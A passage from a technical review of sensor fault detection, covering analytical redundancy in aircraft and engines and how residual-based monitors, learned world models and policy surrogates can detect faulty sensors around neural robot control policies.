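For the pressure sensors, a drift triggered the alarm at about the same error as a sudden bias. For the speed sensors, a drift triggered it at nearly twice the error, which suggests that the filters were following the drifting reading. Merrill (1984), in *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines Using Analytical Redundancy*, reports similar evidence from an earlier simulation. The software handled seven of 16 slow drifts unacceptably, and five of those seven were in the rotor-speed sensors. The filters relied heavily on these sensors, so their estimates followed slow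 errors in the readings. Reducing this reliance would have made the estimates less accurate.

In the engine tests, Merrill and colleagues also made up to four sensors fail a few seconds apart, in six sequences. The software identified every fault in the right order. It also handled simultaneous faults in both pressure sensors, although it was not designed to.

In the most demanding test, they disabled all five sensors and then took the engine from idle to about 75 percent of full power and back. The controller used the model's estimates in place of the five missing readings, but still received measurements of the surrounding air and its own actuators. The engine followed its commands with little or no overshoot, which is strong evidence that the model was accurate, at least for that engine.

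The results in the table come from one flight condition. In *Turbofan engine demonstration of sensor failure detection*, Merrill and Delaat later reported tests over a large part of the F100's flight envelope, including supersonic conditions. The programme also produced one unplanned alarm, when the software flagged a brief disturbance in the temperature signal. The disturbance did not return after engineers replaced a suspect amplifier.

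A much simpler system had already flown on an F-15 with an F100 engine. According to Merrill's 1984 survey, most of its sensors had duplicates. For burner pressure, the software calculated a substitute value from compressor speed and the pressure and temperature at the engine inlet. It rejected the sensor if its reading differed from the calculated value by more than 25 percent. There were no false alarms during the flights, but such a wide tolerance cannot catch soft faults. Two sensors failed. One had a duplicate, and the other went to the top of its range. Neither failure tested the calculated substitutes, so the flights provided little evidence about the model-based part of the system.

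### Turbulence and blocked airspeed probes

DIGITAC, a US Air Force programme that tested digital flight control on an A-7D, used analytical redundancy to isolate faults in paired sensors, much as the F-8 did. Hendrick (1985), in *Application of Analytical Redundancy*, reports that false alarms required considerable redesign and tuning. The changes solved the problem except in extreme turbulence, such as another aircraft's jetwash, because violent air can change a vane's reading as abruptly as a fault can.

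Airspeed sensors remain a difficult case. A pitot tube measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and the aircraft subtracts the still-air pressure, measured at a separate port, to calculate airspeed. If insects or dirt block the tube completely, it holds a constant pressure. The indicated airspeed then rises as the aircraft climbs and falls as it descends, which looks like a drift. If the port is blocked too, the reading stays constant. According to a 2020 Airbus article cited by Janakiraman, Schopferer and de Visser in *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter*, obstructed pitot tubes caused 44 of 55 reported cases of unreliable airspeed at take-off. Such blockages are more likely after an aircraft has been parked for a long time, when several tubes may be affected at once.

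Janakiraman and colleagues note that earlier researchers had applied a related method to recorded flight data with simulated faults, but without stuck or drifting airspeed readings. They added both kinds of fault to ten minutes of data from a detailed simulator of a small business jet. Their software runs two nonlinear Kalman filters, only one of which includes a possible airspeed fault in its state, and calculates which fits the data better. The model uses accelerometers, gyros and the equations of motion, so it needs no aerodynamic data for the aircraft.

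The results depended heavily on the type of fault. Without measurement noise, the software detected a sudden error of about 2 m/s immediately. With a slow drift, the estimated error followed the true one from the start, but the probability calculation took 30 seconds to indicate a fault. Stuck readings disrupted that calculation and caused spikes in the corrected airspeed. With noise added, a sudden error also caused many false alarms, and manoeuvres disrupted the choice between the filters. The corrected airspeed for the sudden error still stayed close to the true value. The F-8 and DIGITAC teams faced the same difficulties, which remain even though modern filters handle nonlinear motion much better.

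### Why airliners still rely on duplicate sensors

Computing power has not been the main obstacle for a long time. Even on the F-8's computers, the software took only 5.6 of every 60 milliseconds when there was no fault, and Deckert compares its complexity to that of ordinary navigation software.

The potential gain in reliability is also large. In *Analytical Sensor Redundancy Assessment*, Mulcare, Downing and Smith (1988) studied an airliner-type control system for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using an observer to break the tie when the last two sensors of a type disagreed. The calculated probability of losing a system with paired sensors over ten hours fell from about 9 in 1,000 to 4 in a million when they added self-tests and the observer. Self-tests alone made little difference. But they counted a pair as working whenever either sensor worked, which assumes that the tie-breaker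 always chooses correctly. The observer in their simulations also modelled the aircraft's dynamics exactly, which no real observer can do.

Keeping the model accurate takes a lot of work. An aircraft's response to the controls changes as it changes speed and altitude and burns fuel, so the observer's matrices must change too. Mulcare and colleagues warn that the comparison with the sensors otherwise becomes invalid. Merrill describes combining linear models from 76 operating points for the F100 engine. Voting among duplicate sensors avoids this work because three healthy airspeed sensors should agree whatever the aircraft is doing.

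Tuning is also a problem for a fleet. Deckert's team spent a long time analysing recorded flights to correct for the errors of one aircraft's sensors. Deckert writes that the method would "clearly be impractical" if engineers had to repeat this work for every aircraft, or whenever a mechanic replaced a sensor. Deckert recommended software that estimates the errors of individual sensors as it runs. The F-8 already did this for its rate gyros, correcting biases of about half a degree per second. However, one sensor's error can appear in several residuals, which makes it harder to trace to that sensor.

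Certification adds to the cost. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a voting system largely from the failure rates of its parts, provided they account for common causes. A model-based monitor also needs evidence about false alarms and missed detections in every flight condition, including rare ones such as jetwash. Mulcare and colleagues point out that nobody can test such software exhaustively. After each change, engineers must test the altered parts and confirm that nothing else has changed. In their view, the choice depends mainly on whether removing a few sensors saves enough over an aircraft's life to pay for the additional software. For an airliner that already carries three of each critical sensor, the savings have usually been too small.

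That may change where duplicate sensors share a weakness. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* describes analytical redundancy as an approach engineers are still exploring. It also reports that Boeing designed an enhanced angle-of-attack system partly to stop faulty data from spreading through the aircraft.

Some systems of this kind have entered airline service, generally where they need only a small model. Boeing's 777 has a fault-tolerant air-data and inertial system, which Janakiraman and colleagues describe as the first commercial system of its type. Its gyros and accelerometers are mounted at skewed angles, so the system can use their geometry to check them against one another, without a model of how the aircraft flies. Boeing tested the system by replaying recorded flight data through production units with faults added at random.

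Airbus uses a model-based monitor on the A380 to detect one type of fault. A defect in the electronics that position a control surface, including its position sensor, can make the surface oscillate and overload the structure. The flight-control computer predicts the surface's position from the command, using a model of the hydraulic actuator, and subtracts the prediction from the measured position to get a residual. It counts how often the residual alternately crosses a positive and a negative threshold. The monitor needs a model of only one actuator, and because it counts repeated swings, a constant model error does not by itself trigger an alarm.

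## What is missing when a neural policy has no explicit state estimate?

Suppose a neural network drives the robot on a line. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the readings y_p and y_v and outputs an acceleration u. The parity residuals r₁ and r₂ still work, because they contain only readings, commands and constants from the plant model. The residuals, and an observer running beside the robot, work the same way whether u comes from a network, a control law or a person with a joystick.

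What an end-to-end policy lacks is several things that a conventional controller with a Kalman filter produces anyway.

| What fault handling needs | Controller with a Kalman filter | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | At the filter's input | At the network's input |
| Commands | At the controller's output | At the network's output |
| Plant model | Already in the filter | Engineers must supply it |
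| Prediction of each reading | C x̂(k) at every sample | None |
| Expected size of the residual | Covariance S | None |
| A place to drop a faulty sensor | The filter's correction step | None |

Engineers train many of these policies in a simulator, so a plant model often exists. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid's walking policy while varying joint friction from a tenth to ten times its default value, and motor stiffness from half to double. Training like this makes a policy tolerate many different plants, whereas a residual requires one model that is close to the actual robot. A policy may therefore walk well on a robot whose model is too imprecise for a tight threshold on the residual.

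The model must also cover everything between the network and the motors. Pan and colleagues' policy outputs target joint angles, and a simple inner controller converts the difference between the target and measured angles into torque. On a real robot, the inner controller usually reads the same joint sensors as the policy, so a sensor fault can enter the loop through both.

Without the innovation covariance S, engineers can record the residual during healthy runs and set a threshold from its spread. This works if the recordings cover everything the robot will do.

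Without an explicit state estimate, a neural policy also lacks a step where a faulty sensor can be dropped, and that step is harder to replace. A Kalman filter can skip the correction from a faulty sensor and still give the controller an estimate in the usual format, as NASA's F100 software did. A network trained on 50 inputs still needs 50 numbers, and zero is not a neutral substitute for a missing reading. Pan and colleagues' policy receives joint angles relative to a default pose, so a zero means that the joint is exactly in that pose.

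For a joint sensor, the missing prediction can at least be calculated from the robot's geometry and the laws of motion, but there is no similarly simple equation for a camera image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, which depend on every object, surface and light in view. Engineers can calculate where the robot's own gripper should appear, but that checks only a small part of the image. A camera fault can also leave every pixel value plausible, so that a range check would miss it. For example, if someone knocks the camera mount by 2 degrees, everything a metre away appears about 3.5 cm from where it should be.

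### Is there an estimate inside the network?

A policy that acts well on incomplete readings must keep some summary of the past. In theory, the ideal summary is the belief, the probability of each possible state given all readings and commands so far. A Kalman filter's estimate and covariance are one way to represent this belief.

Recurrent networks, which carry internal values from one time step to the next, can learn something similar without being explicitly trained to do so. Lambrechts and Bolland (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained such networks only to predict future reward. During training, the internal values shared more information with the belief about quantities that mattered for the task, and less with the belief about quantities that did not. This only partly helps fault detection, because a quantity that is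 useless for earning reward can still be the one that would expose a bad sensor.

Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that if the state changes deterministically, even a linear recurrent memory can reproduce the belief exactly, up to a fixed final conversion into probabilities. Their proof does not establish that training will find such a memory.

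Researchers usually examine a trained network by fitting a probe, a simple regression that predicts a known quantity from the network's internal values while the network stays fixed. They score the probe by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Pan and colleagues fitted linear probes to three successive layers of their policy and tested them in simulated environments not used for fitting. At the last layer before the action, R² was 0.76 for the body's linear velocity, 0.50 for joint velocities and 0.46 for the body's rate of rotation.

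The first figure is impressive because the policy has no sensor for linear velocity and must infer it. The last is surprising because the rate of rotation is one of the policy's inputs. The score for all 50 inputs together, weighted by how much they vary, was 0.97, so the probe can recover individual quantities poorly even when the overall score is good.

These scores also correspond to fairly large errors. An R² of 0.76 leaves 24 percent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.24, or about half, of the quantity's standard deviation. If a robot's speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the probe's typical error is about 0.25 m/s, and a sensor bias of 0.3 m/s shifts the difference between reading and probe by only 1.2 times that error. Pan and colleagues also trained the network to reconstruct these quantities through a second output, so a probe on an ordinary policy may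 well be less accurate.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports linear probes of the image-and-language part of one VLA, MolmoBot. This part receives no joint readings, so any information it holds about the arm must come from the images. The probes were fitted on data from many arm poses and tested in held-out simulated houses. They predicted the gripper's position with an R² of 0.92 and the target object's position with an R² of 0.75, with errors along each axis smaller than the gripper's width.

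This estimate could help detect faulty joint sensors because it does not use their readings. The joint readings and the arm's geometry give a second value for the gripper's position, and the difference between the two values is a residual. This check would probably miss joint errors that move the calculated position by only a centimetre or two, and it would fail if the camera froze.

### Why decoding a state is not enough

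Most internal estimates lack that independence. If the robot's speed sensor reads 1.3 m/s when the true speed is 1 m/s, the network's internal speed may also become 1.3 m/s. The probe then also reads 1.3 m/s and the residual is zero, as it was for the unknown-input observer that copied its speed from the sensor. The designer of an observer can calculate from A, C and L how fast the estimate follows a fault. A network has no L, so engineers would have to inject faults and measure the response, which may differ between situations.

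A probe fitted on healthy data may itself also become inaccurate when a fault pushes the network's internal values outside the range of that data. R² would not reveal this, because it is an average over the test data and doesn't measure the error at a particular moment.

Internal estimates can be badly wrong even with healthy sensors. Pan and colleagues tracked the slope reconstructed from their humanoid's network memory as the robot walked blind into stairs with a slope of about 0.3 radians. The estimate was 0.175 radians at first contact, overshot to more than 0.5 about 0.4 seconds later, and was approaching the true value only after a second. A monitor that compared this estimate with a healthy slope sensor would probably have raised an alarm at every staircase.

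In MolmoBot, the part that generates actions infers the stage of the task from the arm's motion. When the researchers froze the arm while it was still reaching for an object, the decoded stage shifted towards grasping, and the policy commanded a closed gripper more often. The sensors were working correctly in this test, but a stuck joint sensor also makes an arm appear to have stopped, so it might cause the same mistake.

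A fault detector also needs to predict the next reading, which requires more than the present state. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, simple probes can decode how a quantity will change under the planned actions, and that more flexible probes raise R² by at most about 0.03.

Pan and colleagues' second output comes closer still, because it predicts the next set of noise-free readings. They use it only in training and analysis, but subtracting its prediction from the actual readings would give a residual. They also ran it for one second on its own predictions instead of new readings, much like an uncorrected observer. The predicted robot kept climbing during steady stair climbing, but toppled into an unstable pose just after the first contact with a step.

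None of this supplies a covariance. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a recurrent policy whose memory consists of an explicit mean and measure of uncertainty. A Kalman filter's output has the same form, but the filter derives its covariance S from a stated model of the plant and its noise. A learned uncertainty has to be checked against data before it is used to set a threshold.

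### Policies with an estimator beside them

Many learned controllers have an explicit state estimate. Gammelli and colleagues describe a spectrum from modular to fully end-to-end designs, and legged robots span most of it. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes a state estimator as the typical source of quantities such as the body's position and velocity.

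*Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses a conventional design on a Unitree Go2 robot dog, pairing a learned policy that runs 50 times a second with a Kalman-filter-based estimator that runs 500 times a second. Although a network chooses the actions, the filter's innovations are still available for all the tests described earlier.

More often, the estimator is a network too. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) trains an estimator and a policy at the same time, and the policy receives both the estimated state and the raw readings. *STEP* (2026) does much the same for a humanoid, with an estimator that calculates the body's velocity from the last five sets of readings. *START* (2025) is closer to the end-to-end design because its estimator passes on not only velocity, foot contacts and terrain heights, but also unlabelled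 values that get their meaning from training.

These estimators provide only part of what is missing. They mostly estimate quantities that the robot has no sensor for, such as its body velocity, so there is no reading to compare with the estimate. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) trains its velocity estimator with squared error, which gives a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty. Even if engineers swapped in an estimator that ignores a faulty sensor, the policy would still receive the faulty reading directly. In STEP, for example, the policy receives 77 numbers from the robot's own sensors as well as the three in the velocity estimate.

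An estimator that predicts one sensor from others is much more useful. In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid with and without its inertial measurement unit (IMU). For each policy, they also trained a separate network to estimate the direction of gravity, the rate of rotation and the linear velocity from the same inputs. The table gives the results in simulation.

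| Inputs besides the joint readings | Robots that stayed up | Estimator's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| IMU and previous command | 96.1% | 0.21 |
| Previous command | 90.4% | 0.33 |
| Neither | 89.1% | 0.41 |

The estimator in the second row never receives the IMU's readings, so an IMU fault cannot directly affect its output. On a robot that has an IMU, comparing the estimate with the IMU's readings would give a residual, as with a dedicated observer. The estimator's error grew when Bhatt and colleagues removed the previous command from its inputs, which fits the rule that a residual needs commands as well as readings. The gap between a joint's commanded and measured angles indicates how hard the joint is pushing, which in turn indicates how the robot is leaning on its feet.

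Designers who care only about performance have no strong reason to add an explicit state estimate to the policy's inputs. When Bhatt and colleagues added one for a task in which a humanoid finds and traps a football by touch, average success fell from 92.9 to 86.5 percent. Success rates also varied far more between training runs, although the best run improved from 94.3 to 99.3 percent. Pan and colleagues compared their policy, which drops its reconstructions after training, with DreamWaQ, which has an explicit velocity estimator. Their policy reached 15 percent higher terrain levels and used 44 percent less computation.

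### How policies react to bad joint and inertial readings

The harm from a faulty sensor depends heavily on how much the policy uses that sensor. Walking policies depend on joint and inertial readings at every step. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026), a gyroscope bias of 0.3 rad/s stopped a simulated Go2 from walking properly in all 16 runs. With an offset in one thigh sensor, it walked in only 3 of 16 runs.

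For robot arms with cameras, the same kind of fault can make almost no difference. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, with noise added to the hand position and orientation reported to the policy. Average success was 93.1 percent at the middle of five noise levels and 93.2 percent without noise. OpenVLA-OFT kept its normal 97 percent success on one group of tasks even when the reported values were random or frozen.

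Cui and colleagues traced this to the models, three of which never pass the reported position to the network. In OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest noise, 5 cm and 8 degrees, changed the first action by only about 7 percent of its typical size. In π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, the change was no larger than the model's random variation. X-VLA, the exception, commands absolute hand positions and so needs the hand's current position. The strongest noise lowered its success rate by about 20 percentage points.

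These results do not show that VLAs tolerate faulty joint sensors. In the main test, only the policy received noisy values, while the inner controller that moves the arm received the true ones. When Cui and colleagues added 2 cm of noise to the inner controller's estimate, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 47 percent, compared with 96 percent when only the policy received the noise. On a real arm, a bad joint sensor would often affect both. Most of these tests also used noise, which partly averages out, instead of a lasting bias.

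Other policies rely on these readings far more. *PredVLA* (2026) describes a model with fewer than a million parameters that uses incoming observations to correct its predictions. Replacing a quarter of its observation of the robot's own state with values from an unrelated run lowered the success rate by about 5 percentage points on two groups of tasks, but by almost 50 on a third. Corrupting half of the visual observation lowered it by less than 5 points on all three.

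Training seems to explain part of the difference. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) finds that policies trained on both images and joint readings tend to overfit to the positions in their training data. Removing the joint readings raised the success rate from 0 to 85 percent when the researchers changed the height of the task, and from 6 to 64 percent when they moved it sideways. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) warns that a policy trained on absolute joint positions can fail badly if the robot starts a few centimetres from its usual place. The sensors are healthy in that case, but a constant sensor bias gives the network similarly unfamiliar readings.

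How the robot's state enters the network may also matter. According to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), π0.5 receives the state as text, OpenVLA-OFT receives it as extra values among the words and images, and Nvidia's GR00T N1 feeds it directly to the part that generates actions. A result for one VLA therefore may not hold for another. None of these experiments tested a biased force sensor.

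### Frozen and black cameras

A policy that ignores its joint readings has to rely on its cameras. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T with either a black image, equivalent to a dropout, or a single frame repeated endlessly, equivalent to a stuck sensor. One camera viewed the scene and another was on the robot's wrist. The table gives results for a version of π0.5 that also received the robot's state, when the fault was present from the start.

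| Camera fault | Tasks completed | Runs that moved another object by over 2 cm | Runs in which a joint exceeded its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 38.0% |

The frozen image is the more dangerous fault because it removes feedback while still looking like valid input. If the image never shows the hand getting closer to the object, the policy can keep commanding the same approach, just as the robot on a line keeps driving towards a mark when its stuck sensor reading never reaches that mark.

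A sensor fault is also harder to notice from the policy's behaviour. With a frozen wrist camera, the commands during the first 20 steps, or about one second, pointed in almost exactly the same direction as commands with a working camera. Between steps 50 and 79, the two were essentially unrelated. A monitor that checked only for unusual commands would have little evidence of the fault during the first second, but a check for repeated images could detect it within a few frames.

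Joint readings helped with a black camera but hardly at all with a frozen one. With a black wrist camera, the version of π0.5 that did not receive the robot's state as input completed no tasks. On a real WidowX arm, π0.5 with the state as input completed 9 of 10 trials with a black scene camera and 5 of 10 with a frozen one, but none when the wrist camera had either fault.

Smaller camera errors also matter if they begin partway through a task, as real faults often do. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen policies twice on each case, with identical actions until something changed in one of the two runs. A lasting camera shift or the onset of image noise lowered success rates by 13.3 to 49.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. Image noise alone lowered one policy's success rate from 43.4 percent to 0.3 percent.

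### A stuck sensor or a stuck joint?

Faulty motors and joints do at least as much damage as faulty sensors, but they are a different kind of fault because the sensor readings remain correct. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm at a time. The average success rate for π0.5 fell from 96.6 to 48.4 percent, and ranged from zero to 87 percent depending on which joint was locked.

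A locked joint and a stuck joint sensor can produce the same readings: a constant angle while the arm is commanded to move. As part of their remedy, Jo and colleagues use a network to infer which joint is faulty from recent changes in the joint readings. This suits the faults they studied, but a detector that relies only on these readings could easily mistake a stuck sensor for a locked joint, leading to the wrong correction of the arm's motion. A camera can distinguish the two faults because the arm visibly moves if only the sensor is stuck.

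## Can a monitor outside the policy find the faulty sensor?

Engineers can run a monitor beside a neural policy without changing the policy, because computing a residual requires only readings, commands and a model. The faults the monitor can find depend mostly on what it models. The table compares four kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What it models | What engineers must supply | Can it identify the faulty sensor? |
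|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based observer | The plant, from equations | An accurate plant model | Yes, if the sensors have enough redundancy |
| Learned dynamics or world model | The plant, from data | Recordings of healthy operation | Sometimes, from which predictions fail |
| Surrogate of the policy | How the policy's actions depend on each reading | Recordings of readings and actions | Often, for sensors that affect the actions |
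| Action or progress monitor | Normal behaviour during a task | Successful runs or a description of the task | No |

### An observer beside the policy

Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, simulated a quadcopter on which a neural policy controls yaw (heading) and conventional controllers handle altitude, roll and pitch. Wafi trained the policy without faults. The policy's only inputs are the yaw reading, its difference from the target, and the running total of that difference.

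An observer runs alongside the policy and treats each possible fault as an added state, like the bias-estimating filter described earlier. The software subtracts the estimated sensor fault from the reading before the policy receives it, so the policy needs no retraining. If the fault is constant and nothing disturbs the aircraft, the estimate converges to the true value. Otherwise, the error stays within a limit that grows with how fast the fault changes and how large the disturbances are. A steady wind can therefore make the observer estimate a fault that does not exist.

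The method also requires the readings to determine the fault. For sensor faults alone, Wafi's condition becomes

rank [A − I, 0; C, E_s] = n + r,

where the semicolon separates the upper and lower rows of blocks, n is the number of state quantities, r is the number of possible faults, and E_s marks the readings they affect. In words, no constant shift of the state may look like a constant sensor error. For the robot on a line, a speed bias gives a rank of 3, as required. A position bias gives only 2, because the matrix column for the bias is identical to the column for the position itself.

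The quadcopter has the same problem. In Wafi's linear model, the sensors measure altitude and three angles, but nothing depends on the values of these quantities, only on how fast they change. The condition therefore fails for a constant error in any of the four readings. As with the robot's position bias, only another measurement, such as a compass reading for yaw, would solve this.

Some physical checks do not need a full plant model. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a monitor for VLAs that compares motion in the camera image with the motion implied by the arm's geometry, joint readings and recent actions, and also checks whether the images are fresh. When the researchers replayed a frozen image, the most dangerous camera fault from the previous section, the monitor stopped the robot safely in every trial. The motion comparison alone would not show whether the camera or the joint sensors were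 wrong, but a repeated image points to the camera.

### Learned models as residual generators

If engineers have no accurate equations for a machine, they can fit a model to recordings of it. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (de Silva, Callaham and colleagues, 2020) did this for an aircraft. The aircraft had no neural policy, but the test is valuable because the sensor failures were real. The software learned a linear model that predicted one failure-prone sensor's readings from its own recent readings and those of 25 other sensors, then ran the model as an observer. A decision tree, a learned set of if–then rules, raised an alarm based on the average squared innovation and the raw readings.

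The sensor failed on ten of the fifteen test flights. The software detected nine of these failures, all within 12 seconds. It missed the tenth because the decision tree relied on a signal that normally showed when the sensor was in use, and that signal was off for the whole flight. On another flight, the software raised false alarms for a total of about 50 minutes. De Silva and colleagues suspect that a duplicate sensor had malfunctioned. The learned model predicted the monitored sensor by averaging its reading about equally with those of three similar sensors. It therefore in effect compared duplicate sensors and, like any such comparison, could flag the healthy sensor when a duplicate was faulty.

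The decision tree also had to be trained on the types of fault it would be tested on. In a simulation of an airspeed sensor in turbulence, a tree trained only on total failures did no better than chance on a test that also included drift, slow oscillation and increased noise. A tree trained on all four types classified 98.7 percent of samples correctly.

For a robot with many sensors or a camera, the learned model is usually a neural network. Engineers call it a world model if it predicts future observations from recent observations and actions. Some methods train a world model together with the policy and discard it afterwards. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept the world model as a monitor. At each step, it predicted the next 16 observations. Once those observations arrived, the software calculated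 the average absolute error of the predictions.

In one simulation, Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of an arm's elbow joint partway through a task. The average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, but it had reached about 1.5 earlier in the run, while the healthy arm was picking up a ball. A threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm then would have missed the fault. The errors in individual quantities were more useful, because the clearest mismatch was in the elbow's rotational speed. Domberg and Schildbach therefore suggest monitoring individual quantities or small groups of them.

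This helps somewhat with isolation, but less for sensors than for motors, because a faulty reading is also an input to the network and can spoil its predictions of other, healthy readings. Domberg and Schildbach did not inject any sensor faults.

### Tests with faulty readings

Other researchers have tested prediction errors on corrupted readings. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) introduced a set of such tests, including sensor shutdown, calibration failure and drift. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used a later set in which the noise in each reading depends on the noise one or two steps before, so errors persist for a while but are not constant biases.

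The table compares two fault detectors. One is a group of neural networks that predict the next state. The other is a much simpler method that averages the last ten values of each reading, measures how similar the latest value is to the other nine, and checks whether this pair of numbers is unusual compared with training data. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

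| Simulated task | Noise depends on | Next-state networks | Two simple statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | One or two earlier steps | 0.51–0.62 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Reaching with an arm | One earlier step | 0.81–0.87 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Reaching with an arm | Two earlier steps | 0.50–0.51 | 0.77–0.80 |

The simple detector outscored the networks in 11 of the 12 tests summarised in this table. The exception was the strongest one-step noise in the reaching task, where it scored 0.82 and the networks scored 0.87. Aljaafari and colleagues argue that methods based on prediction error do not capture patterns that extend over several steps. This fits the parity residual r₁, in which a position bias appears for only one sample.

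The average of recent readings does not have this problem, because the detector compares it with the range seen in training. If a robot always works in the same place, even a constant position bias can remain detectable. However, a healthy robot sent somewhere new can also look faulty. The simple detector also scored between 0.70 and 0.87 when the researchers disturbed the plant instead of the readings, so it can detect that something has changed but not whether a sensor is the cause. Its final score is also an average over all readings, so it doesn't show which reading is most unusual.

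*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which the plant's behaviour changes slowly over 200 steps. The first part of this change is almost indistinguishable from normal operation, so the test favours CUSUM over detectors that judge each sample separately.

### When an unfamiliar situation looks like a fault

A learned model is accurate only near its training data, so its prediction error also rises when healthy sensors measure something new. Domberg and Schildbach showed this by hitting a 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The prediction error peaked immediately, although every sensor was measuring the motion correctly. The real aircraft also climbed more slowly than the simulated one, so the predicted vertical speed was wrong throughout the flight. A biased speed sensor could have produced a similar mismatch.

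For policies with cameras, an unfamiliar view can have a lasting effect on a world model's residual. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) measured this residual on four simulated tasks after changing either the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. The residual persisted and kept varying throughout the runs, so it could eventually trigger a CUSUM alarm.

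*Foresight* (2026) uses a world model's predictions to detect failing tasks and calibrates its alarm threshold on successful runs. Its limit on false alarms holds only if deployment conditions match those of the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) instead uses the network's own uncertainty to detect failures in a two-armed robot, and reports a failure detection rate 3.8 percent above that of the next-best learned method. Uncertainty is a sensible reason to stop a robot, but it can come from either a broken sensor or a strange object, which require different remedies.

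### Looking for the pattern of a particular fault

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, separate the two by asking what pattern a particular fault would leave in the residual. Their method, ACTUS, looks for distortions of the commands, such as a rotation or a change in scale. Let δ be the size of the distortion. For a small one, the world model's residual is approximately

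r = Jδ + ε,

where ε is the model's own error and J describes how the prediction would change if the robot executed a slightly distorted command. The software calculates J by differentiating the network, so it needs no examples of faults. It then computes the score

s = JᵀΣ⁻¹r,

where Σ is the covariance of ε, estimated from healthy runs. This is the same calculation as in the generalised likelihood ratio test, with J as the fault's signature.

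Measuring the residual along the fault's direction has a large advantage over measuring its total size when the residual has many components. Suppose it has 200 independent components, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of their squares averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20. A fault that shifts the residual by 3 in one direction adds only 9 to this sum, less than half a standard deviation. If the software measures the residual only along that direction, the shift is three standard deviations.

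Li and colleagues also show that a fault can make the total error smaller. If a weakened motor makes a robot move less, the model has less motion to predict wrongly. In their simulations, the residual's size had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60 for the weakest distortions. Their score was 0.04 to 0.21 higher than the best competing detector's, except where every method did well.

In a test on a real arm with a 10-degree offset in its base joint, the joint readings showed no rotation, but ACTUS estimated 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera. Correcting for this offset reduced the typical error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the variation between repeated runs without the fault.

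Li and colleagues treat the offset as a fault in carrying out commands. A joint sensor that read 10 degrees wrong would have much the same effect, since the joint's inner controller would drive the faulty reading to its target. ACTUS could therefore detect such a fault, but it could not tell a biased sensor from a joint that had slipped. It also covers only the distortions on its list. Any part of the residual that those distortions do not explain can indicate another problem but not identify it.

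The world model's errors also limit how small a fault the monitor can detect. Part of the error stays constant within a session and changes between sessions, so it looks like a small fault. Li and colleagues prove that more data from the same session cannot reveal a distortion smaller than this variation. On the real arm, they used healthy runs from the same session as a reference. This would not work if the fault was present when the session began, because the reference would contain it too.

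### A model of the policy itself

Ziegler and colleagues instead model how the policy responds to its sensors. They studied a walking policy on a simulated Go2 robot dog, without retraining it. Their monitor records the policy's inputs and outputs but needs no access to its weights. From these recordings they fitted a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the policy's 12 joint commands. The policy still controls the robot, and the software uses the surrogate only to diagnose faults.

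The surrogate divides each command into a regular gait and a correction. For joint j at time t,

u_j(t) = g_j(φ, v) + clip[Δ_j(t)]

Δ_j(t) = b_j(φ, v) + Σᵢ c_ij(t).

φ is the phase of the gait, which runs from 0 to 1 in each stride, and v is the commanded speed. The term g_j is the regular movement of the joint, b_j is a baseline correction, and c_ij is the contribution of input i. Each contribution is the scaled input multiplied by a weight that varies smoothly over the stride. The 57 inputs include joint readings, the direction of gravity, foot contacts and the previous commands. Clipping keeps the total correction between −0.15 and 0.15.

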